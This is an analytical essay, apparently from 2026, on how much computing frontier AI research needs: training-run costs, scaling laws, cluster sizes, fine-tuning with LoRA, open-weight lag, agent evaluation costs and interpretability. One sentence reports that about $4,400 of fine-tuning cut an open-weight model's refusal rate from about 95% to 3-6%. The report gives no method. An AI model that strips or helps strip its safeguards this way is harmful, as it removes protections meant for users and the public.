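Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% for pre-training, less for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They then drew random values 50,000 times to see how much the cost estimate varied. For a run like DeepSeek-V3's, these ranges give a cost of $2.6 million to $12 million, and the published cost was $5.6 million.

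MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. It depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That estimate is too low, because Denain and Wu removed the final runs of the video models but not the research behind them. If the video models took a third of the R&D spending, in line with their share of revenue, the share for everything else would be about 18%.

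Final runs' share of spending also understates their share of FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while somebody finds the bug. If OpenAI's research jobs were half as efficient as its final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would be about 18% of the FLOP. Spending is still the better measure of how much of a cluster the final run ties up, since nobody else can use a chip that is sitting idle.

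The companies spent the rest of the money on experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models they never released. A frontier laboratory therefore doesn't spend most of its computing on a few enormous runs that end in a product. But some of the other jobs may have been nearly as large as a final run, so the shares don't prove that nine-tenths of OpenAI's research would have fitted on small clusters.

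### Small runs predict large ones

Many experiments can be small because a model's errors shrink in a fairly regular way as training grows. Developers train several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they can't yet afford. The curve is called a scaling law, and a common form is:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's error in predicting text it has not seen, C is the training computation in FLOP, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. A and α are fitted constants.

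*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model start-up Magic, includes enough data to try this out. It gives the errors of four models trained with roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. On private code, the first three errors were 0.246, 0.222 and 0.202 bits per byte. They fit a constant E of 0.102 plus a part that shrinks by a sixth with every tenfold increase in computation, from 0.144 to 0.120 to 0.100. That part would next shrink to 0.083, so the fourth model should have had an error of about 0.185.

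Its actual error was 0.194. Magic labels the runs only by order of magnitude, so uneven steps in computation between them may explain part of the miss. If each step was exactly tenfold, ten times the computation brought the improvement that the curve predicts for three times. Still, the three small runs together used only about a ninth of the large run's computation, and the prediction based on them had the right direction and rough size of improvement. OpenAI did better with GPT-4, predicting parts of its performance from runs that used at most a thousandth of the computation.

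Small runs can also mislead developers about which method to choose. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that some inventions save more computation in larger runs. One of them is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. Testing only at small sizes would lead a laboratory to underrate such a method, so it needs some fairly large experiments before committing to a final run. A scaling law for prediction error also doesn't show whether customers will find the model useful, which became an expensive problem with GPT-4.5.

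### One site can hold many runs

An operator can split a cluster's chips among several jobs or give each job all of them in turn. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, then the largest site, could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. In the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI took to train GPT-4, the site could do about 70 such runs side by side. It could also do them one after another, in little more than a day each, if the batches could grow enough to keep all the chips busy.

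GPT-4 was the most capable model in the world in 2023, so a training run in any one of those 70 slots would have been a frontier project then. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double the count by the end of 2026. The site could now do about 250 runs of GPT-4's size (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each) or ten of Grok 4's size in 100 days, based on the estimate of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for that period.

### Lockwood's case against giant clusters

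If experiments fit on part of a cluster, perhaps final runs do too. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that they do and that the industry has already learned this from hard experience. Lockwood helped design very large training clusters at Microsoft and supported the training of one very large model there. He now works for VAST, which sells data storage. A storage company can supply clusters of any size, so it isn't obvious which way his job would bias him. He gave the argument as an eight-minute conference talk, posted it in May 2026, and describes it as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion.

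Lockwood's main example is a model he doesn't name, but the dates match GPT-4.5. Microsoft built a huge cluster for the successor to GPT-4, and Lockwood says OpenAI used all of it. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 and had withdrawn it from developers by July. At launch it cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, the company's mainstream model. Lockwood infers from this that one copy needed about 120 chips to run, compared with eight for GPT-4o. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

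Meanwhile OpenAI succeeded with its first reasoning model, o1, which it trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Lockwood thinks OpenAI trained o1 on an older and smaller cluster. The evidence is circumstantial. The two models came out within months of each other, and Microsoft never mentioned a second giant cluster.

He also describes the work of training at this scale. The chips are the first off the production line, the networks are new too, and faults appear that nobody has seen before. Specialists have to watch the run day and night for weeks, and it may still go wrong in a way that makes the model useless. Lockwood looked at data from a couple of dozen production runs and found that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters for hours or days. He doesn't say whose runs they were, so the sample may include few or no frontier models.

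Lockwood grants the giant cluster only one advantage, speed. A run that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000 for roughly the same money, so the team finds out sooner if the model has failed.

He says companies keep building such clusters because of "sunk cost, mostly". Microsoft bought the site for Fairwater in Wisconsin in mid-2023, when GPT-4 had just made sheer size look like the way forward. This explanation is the weakest part of the argument. Sunk cost may explain why a company finishes a building, but the chips cost more than the building and the company buys them later. It also can't explain why a company would use those chips for a training run when customers would pay to use them.

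### Why GPT-5 was smaller

Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) had given a different explanation of much the same events. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, although its final training run was very likely smaller. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found a way to improve a model with less compute and had not yet reached the limits of that method.

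Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that with it, developers could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that would have taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now takes $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI treats the tenfold figure as rough, and it varies by benchmark.

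OpenAI could have applied the new reinforcement learning method to GPT-4.5 itself, but the method needs many trials and a lot of specially made data, and each trial costs more on a larger model. A smaller model was also quicker to get right, which mattered because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had been waiting for something called GPT-5 since 2023.

Epoch AI expected this to end soon. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, the $2 million spent on post-training would grow to $20 million after four months, equal to the pre-training, and $200 million after eight. From then on, more post-training would mean a larger run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5, though it acknowledged that a shortage of good data could prevent this.

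OpenAI's R&D computing budget was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its final training run shrank. More of the money was going to work that a laboratory can, at least in principle, spread over many clusters.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says it was the company's first run on that many chips, but won't discuss the model's size or design. According to Lü's Chinese news report *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), OpenAI vice president Aidan Clark told reporters that the chips were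 for pre-training.

The total FLOP can only be guessed. Nvidia's chief executive identified the chips as Grace Blackwells. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. *GPT-6*, a commentator's timeline (Thompson, 2026), puts pre-training from about January to July, which would bring the total to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 8-bit arithmetic could double that. A range of 1 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is two to six times Grok 4's run. It also includes the 10²⁷ FLOP that Transformer calculated GPT-5 would have needed to continue the growth from one GPT to the next.

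The few other published figures support the same conclusion. Thompson records Elon Musk saying in November 2025 that Grok 5 has 6 trillion weights, twice as many as Grok 4. OpenAI has published measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one unreleased model, predict unseen code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these measurements as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pre-training still improves models. The improvements come from better methods and data as well as larger runs, so they are weaker evidence for the effect of size alone.

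Epoch AI was right about the next flagship, and Lockwood was wrong that better models no longer need bigger machines. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia expects another 400,000 chips to come online for whatever follows Astra, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry is only completing projects already under way.

But Astra doesn't show that larger training runs help on every test. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 61.2 on a broad index of ability, compared with 60.9 for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra improved far more on some newer tests, scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that improvement came from the larger run and how much from better reinforcement learning.

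The cost of serving the model, Lockwood's other objection to size, has become less of a problem. Astra costs developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5.

Astra also supports Lockwood on a narrower point. OpenAI's largest run used only about a seventh of the computing capacity the company was using in December 2025, before most of the run took place. Those 250,000 H100-equivalents would now fill a quarter of Stargate Abilene, but may have filled a much larger share in early 2026, when the site was smaller.

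### Laboratories with a tenth of the computing

If good research required the whole of a giant cluster, laboratories with much smaller clusters would fall far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D. MiniMax and Z.ai together were spending at a rate of about $620 million a year, an eleventh of Anthropic's total. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways such laboratories might make up the difference.

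Poorer laboratories could have better ideas, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect them to innovate faster than richer ones. Scarcity forces them to be economical, and DeepSeek has invented several methods that others now use. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and richer laboratories pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

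Copying other people's ideas takes fewer resources than developing new ones. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories had reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth of the computation o1 did. Leading laboratories also read DeepSeek's papers, so copying goes both ways. Followers still have to run experiments to find out which details matter. Otherwise, final training runs would take up most of their budgets, and at MiniMax and Z.ai they don't.

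The third way is to train on the answers of a stronger model, often called distillation. This needs little data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI thinks could amount to 100 billion tokens. The result depends on the size of the model being trained. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A model with 32 billion weights trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the subjects they were trained for, particularly when they have to recall facts.

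Denain and Wu suggest that distillation might explain why final runs took a larger share of MiniMax's budget, since a company that learns from the leaders can skip experiments. That seems doubtful, because much of the difference comes from MiniMax's video models, and Claude doesn't make videos.

Epoch AI guesses that, overall, distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computation several-fold but doesn't remove it. It puts the growth of frontier runs at fivefold a year, so a laboratory with a tenth of the computation is ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years, or 17 months, behind. If distillation and copying reduce the computation it needs by a factor of three, the delay falls to nine months, and if by a factor of five, to five months. Followers' actual delays are similar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the closed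 models of six to seven months earlier.

This way of keeping up depends on the leaders. They can limit access to their strongest models, as OpenAI did with Astra's most powerful hacking abilities, and then a follower has nothing to distil. A group of countries that relied on a small cluster and answers from other people's models would be just as dependent.

Magic's results are the best evidence that a small laboratory can do more than follow larger ones. For roughly $0.5 million, it trained a model that matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at predicting text, using about a fiftieth of the computation. A run costing about $4 million then produced a model that beat every open-weight base model Magic tested. Both comparisons cover only pre-training and only open-weight models, and the closed laboratories may have equally efficient methods that they keep secret. Magic also says it has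 no cluster of 100,000 chips "yet" and intends to keep scaling, so it doesn't treat efficiency as a substitute for size.

### A minimum size that moves

The collision energy needed to make a Higgs boson doesn't change, but the computation needed to match an existing AI model falls as methods improve. Magic's use of one-fiftieth as much is an extreme case. Meanwhile, the training run needed to lead the field keeps getting larger. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from the trend at the time, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

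Producing a leading model therefore takes a minimum amount of compute, which in late 2026 is probably around 10²⁷ FLOP, or some 250,000 H100-equivalents running for several months. Testing whether a method still works at the largest size takes about as much. For other experiments, a laboratory needs only enough chips to train models of several sizes and fit a curve, and it can train them in different buildings or different years.

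Most frontier research therefore doesn't need the whole cluster at once, and at today's largest sites even the final run doesn't. That could change. Epoch AI has found that the capacity of the largest single site grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, and the compute used in final runs returns to growing fivefold a year without the runs getting longer, the share of the largest site that one run occupies will rise by about half each year. Astra's chips would fill a sixth of Colossus 2, so at that rate a single run would need the whole of the largest site in about four years.

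## How much can be done by fine-tuning models that others have trained?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small amount of data and for a particular purpose. If the developer publishes the weights, thousands of groups can copy them and fine-tune the model for different purposes. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. A thousand organisations that each trained such a model from scratch would spend $10 billion in total. If they copy the weights instead, they pay only for their own fine-tuning.

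Someone with a copy of a model's weights can change the model and test the result without using the cluster that trained it. Physicists around the world also get copies of collision data through CERN's Grid, but those only let them study collisions that have already happened. To try a higher energy or a new detector, they have to go back to the machine.

### Changing every weight, or adding a few

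Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it takes as much memory per weight as the original training, about 16 bytes. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, so it takes more than 80 of Nvidia's B200 chips just to hold the 16.6 trillion bytes needed. Running the model takes one or two bytes per weight and fits on six to eleven chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from September 2025, gives a similar rule of thumb, that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model. Full fine-tuning of the larger Kimi K3 would need over 220 B200s, which is a tiny part of a frontier cluster but more than most university departments have.

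Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces each table of weights, or matrix, W with:

W′ = W + γBA

Here A and B are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. A could then have 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B the reverse. A reduces the 8,192 numbers that enter the layer to 16, and B expands those 16 to 8,192 again, which the model adds to W's usual output. The number 16 is called the rank. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The two methods train very different amounts of numbers:

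Full fine-tuning: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

LoRA: 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144

Full fine-tuning of a matrix with about 67 million weights takes 1,074 megabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per weight. LoRA freezes those weights and trains 0.4% as many numbers. It needs 134 megabytes for the frozen weights, at two bytes each, and 4 megabytes for the numbers it trains, which is about an eighth of the memory in total.

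LoRA saves less arithmetic. For each token, full fine-tuning does three large multiplications for a weight matrix W: one in the forward pass, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to compute the correction to W. LoRA skips only the third. Including the small extra work for A and B, it takes 67% of the operations that full fine-tuning does.

The additions are also easy to store and send. For this matrix they take up half a megabyte, so a company can keep one copy of a large model in memory and serve many customers from it, each with their own additions.

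### When LoRA is good enough

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, at ranks from 1 to 512. It tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, separately for every case. The two methods did equally well on small and medium-sized data sets, as long as LoRA was applied to all the layers. LoRA fell behind when the data held more information than the numbers it adds to the model could store, and sometimes when batches were large.

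A rough calculation gives a limit on how much text LoRA can absorb. Neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and text contains around 1 bit per token that a language model cannot predict. At rank 256, LoRA adds 700 million weights to a Llama model with 8 billion. These added weights could store 1.4 billion bits, enough to memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. Learning general patterns takes less space than memorising, so the practical limit is probably higher. But DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data was 10,000 times larger than 1.4 billion tokens, far more than LoRA could absorb.

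Reinforcement learning provides far less information. If the model gets one score at the end of each attempt, it learns roughly one bit per attempt. One of the laboratory's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits. Even at rank 1, LoRA had 3 million numbers to store this in, and it matched full fine-tuning. The laboratory predicts that a low rank would also be enough to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from 5.3 million attempts. This is a long extrapolation, because the laboratory's own reinforcement learning experiments used models with about 8 billion weights.

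Later studies are slightly less favourable to LoRA. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning was at least as good in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3% to 13% of the weights, many more than in the example above. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) tested both methods on recognising unsafe prompts, where full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The learning rates may explain that gap, because a better choice raised LoRA's score on validation data by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), tuning the learning rate also removed most of the differences between LoRA and its newer variants.

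Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the structure of the weights in very different ways, so models that score equally on the task they were tuned for could still differ on others. For a company with one narrow task, an eightfold saving in memory outweighs that drawback.

### From $200 to $100,000

The cost of a job depends mainly on how many chip-hours it takes. *Vision-Zero* (2025) cites a small reinforcement learning job that took 167 hours on A100 chips to make 25 passes through about 1,400 examples. At $1.25 an hour, the price Macrocosmos paid for its A100s, the job would cost about $210.

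Teaching a model new languages costs more. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the chip hours used to adapt a model to Indian languages. Continued pre-training, which is ordinary pre-training on new text starting from existing weights, took about 35,000 hours on H200 chips. Supervised fine-tuning took 17,000 hours and reinforcement learning only 763. At $2 an hour, the three stages cost about $106,000, including $1,500 for reinforcement learning. These figures leave out tests and failed runs, so the full cost was higher, but still at most a few per cent of DeepSeek-V3's.

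Making a model refuse far fewer requests can be cheap, even when the model is close to the frontier. An estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

### American companies on Chinese weights

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published that report on 20 November. It has some of the best evidence of how businesses use open-weight models. The chairmen regard the practice as a security risk and want to restrict it, but their figures for individual companies are fairly credible because they come largely from the companies' own documents and briefings.

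Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee noted that the company's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap". The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only uses that cost at least $5,000 to compute and serve. DoorDash said it could replace most of them almost immediately, though one would take up to six months.

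Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include this kind of use. Downloads give a rough idea of its extent, though one download can serve millions of people or nobody. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year.

The volume of text is another indication. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that this is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The OpenAI figure was about five months old when they made the comparison, and much of the Fireworks traffic may come from models that nobody has fine-tuned.

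Cursor went much further than Airbnb or DoorDash. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Kimi K2.5 into a specialised coding model. Cursor continued pre-training on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, adjusting all the weights. On Cursor's own test, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then near the frontier. Cursor took the test's tasks from its own engineers' work, which favours a model trained for the same product. The gains on two public tests were smaller but still large, from 47.3 to 61.7 and from 65.1 to 73.7.

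### Reinforcement learning becomes expensive

Training like Cursor's is expensive. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took only 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the pre-training computation, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The study itself used over 400,000 hours on newer GB200 chips, worth roughly $2 million, just to find out how reinforcement learning improves with scale.

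Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, which has 1.02 trillion weights, and $0.9 million for a smaller one. In each step, the larger model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems, totaling about 3 billion tokens. The larger model's score on a software engineering test rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over the run.

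For Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, the newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) says that 85% of the total computation went into the company's own training. If Moonshot's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is the other 15%, Cursor used about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4. The table compares these cases, using DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation wherever a developer has not published a cost:

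| Model | Pre-training | Later training | Later training as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | $5.3 million | $0.2 million | 4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | about $7 million | $0.9 million | 12% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | about $13 million | $2.6 million | 20% |
| Composer 2.5 | about $10 million | about $56 million | 570% |

The last row is a very rough estimate. It relies on a single newsletter's figure and includes continued pre-training. Newer chips also cost less per operation, but reinforcement learning uses them less efficiently. Still, Cursor probably spent several times as much adapting Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot spent on its final training run.

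None of these projects cost nearly as much as a frontier model. Frontier developers don't publish what they spend on reinforcement learning, but indirect evidence suggests that it is a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic said early that year that they could keep increasing this spending at the same rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a single scaling law to pretraining and reinforcement learning and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget.

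Through post-training, a small company can teach a model a format, a style or a narrow task for hundreds or thousands of dollars. Adding a language or a field of knowledge costs more, perhaps $100,000, because it takes a lot of new text. Making a model better at long and varied tasks already costs millions, and matching frontier models at them would probably take a frontier lab's budget.

Much of this expensive work can at least be spread over many sites, as with INTELLECT-2. At Xiaomi, generating attempts made up 43.8% of the cost and grading them 12.7%. Cursor used chips in three regions and generated attempts in the United States and Europe. After each step, it sent the other sites only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

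### Waiting for someone to release the weights

Fine-tuners can only start from what others publish, and the best models are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, using an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the flagship open-weight models Raschka lists were two to six months behind when they came out. These figures count only closed models that the public can use, so the lag behind companies' private models is longer.

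The delay also depends on the task. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months on its general index in early 2026, but its *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that British government testers put the delay in hacking at four to seven months. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were up to a year behind in 2025.

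Fine-tuning also takes time. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, its base model was almost four months old, and Moonshot had already published a successor. Cursor's coding scores suggest that good specialised training can more than make up for an older base in one field, but the result still depends on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that a model with lower pre-training error gets better results from the same amount of reinforcement learning. Cursor saw the same pattern in a smaller Qwen model.

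Cursor no longer relies only on models trained by others. It announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI on Colossus 2, using ten times as much total computation. By the estimate above, that would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the amount used to train Grok 4.

The supply of weights could also shrink. Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from the state, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, but those copies would soon be out of date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long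 it takes a person. It puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind, and the length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.7

If releases stopped for a year and the trend continued, the lag would grow to 16.4 months and the ratio to about 8. Fine-tuners could close some of the gap by training the old weights better, but at rising cost.

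## Do evaluation and interpretability need a central facility?

Evaluators test what a trained model can do and how it behaves. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside the model that produce this behaviour. Like fine-tuners, both groups start from weights that somebody else has paid to train, and they need far fewer chips than training required. But the most capable models are closed, so outsiders need the developer's permission for some of this work.

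### What a test of an agent costs

An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, which it uses over many steps to complete a task. To test one, an evaluator needs a set of tasks, a separate virtual computer for each attempt, and a program that checks the results. Another program, the scaffold, carries out the model's commands and shows it what happened. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and the evaluator pays for every token the model reads or writes:

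cost = tasks × attempts per task × (tokens read × price + tokens written × price)

*CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle the finances of construction projects, has 40 tasks with five attempts at each. The 200 attempts read about 9.9 million tokens and write 0.3 million. Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to the price list in *TraceBench* (2026), so the whole test would cost:

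9.9 × $5 + 0.3 × $25 = $57

The same tokens would cost $114 on GPT-6 Astra and less than $3 on an open-weight model.

Long tasks are far more expensive. An attempt in CFAgentBench takes about 51,000 tokens. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), where agents had up to 90 minutes for each task, Grok 4.5 used 8.9 million tokens per task. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold sends it the whole record again each time. If each step adds a tokens to the record, then over n steps the model reads:

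a + 2a + 3a + … + na = a × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Grok 4.5 took 197 steps per task on average, so its 8.9 million tokens correspond to about 460 new tokens per step. In an attempt with twice as many steps, the model reads about four times as much text. Some developers charge less for text the model has already processed, and for Opus 4.6 the discount is 90%.

### From $800 to $250,000

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public project, led from Princeton University, that tested nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The project's software spread them over hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. No attempt depends on another, so the machines can be anywhere, as with the computers that analyse collisions for CERN.

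Ndzomga (2026) calculated in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that testing one agent on most of these benchmarks typically cost about $800. One agent, however, cost $2,829 on a single benchmark. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. In a web-browsing test described in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

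Newer tests allow more time and cost more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 77 tasks and gave agents three hours for each. The average cost per task rose from $10.80 in July to $48.40 in October. That is close to the fourfold increase expected from twice as many steps, though the models and some of the tasks changed too.

GPT-6 Astra cost far more than the average. It solved 37 tasks at about $101 each and failed 40 at about $664 each, since an agent that cannot finish keeps working until its time runs out. A single attempt at every task cost around $30,000, nearly 90% of it for failures. The hardest tasks, which are the most useful for finding the limits of a model's ability, are also the most expensive to include. Li and colleagues say they stopped at three hours to limit the cost.

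Even 77 tasks are too few for a precise score. If they are a random sample of tasks of this kind, Astra's score of 48% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, nearly as large as its 6.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 620 tasks, and one attempt at each would cost roughly $250,000.

Evaluators also need to repeat each task, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. On one customer-service test, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running every task eight times would have raised the cost of the Princeton project from $40,000 to about $320,000.

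Testers can save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga found that keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and hardly changes the ranking of agents. But an agent's full score is much harder to predict from such a subset than its rank. A company choosing a model may only need a ranking, whereas a government tester wants to know how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, regardless of how it ranks.

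A few evaluations need their own AI chips because the agent has to train models as part of the task. A small rented server is enough for two of them, RE-Bench and PaperBench. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, has seven tasks of up to eight hours on at most six H100s, so one attempt at each takes no more than 336 chip-hours. PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent.

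*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that testing AI abilities thoroughly costs millions of dollars a year. That is too much for most university groups but well under 1% of CERN's budget. Evaluation therefore meets none of the four conditions for a single shared instrument. Evaluators could still save a lot by sharing results, since a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model. To avoid this, they would need to use a common file format and routinely publish full records, as the Princeton team did with 2.5 billion tokens of logs.

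### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next as the model processes text. Activations change with every token, while the model's weights stay the same. Researchers can record activations and look for patterns, or change them and see how the answer changes. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which setting just three activations in a small Llama model makes it write "lie" where it would have written "truth".

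Customers of a closed model receive only its text, so they cannot do such experiments, which require running the weights on a machine that records or changes the activations. The researcher doesn't need to own the weights, though, if their owner will run the experiment and send back the results.

A single activation is usually hard to interpret, because a model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate them. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original list from it:

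f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ sets small values to zero. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

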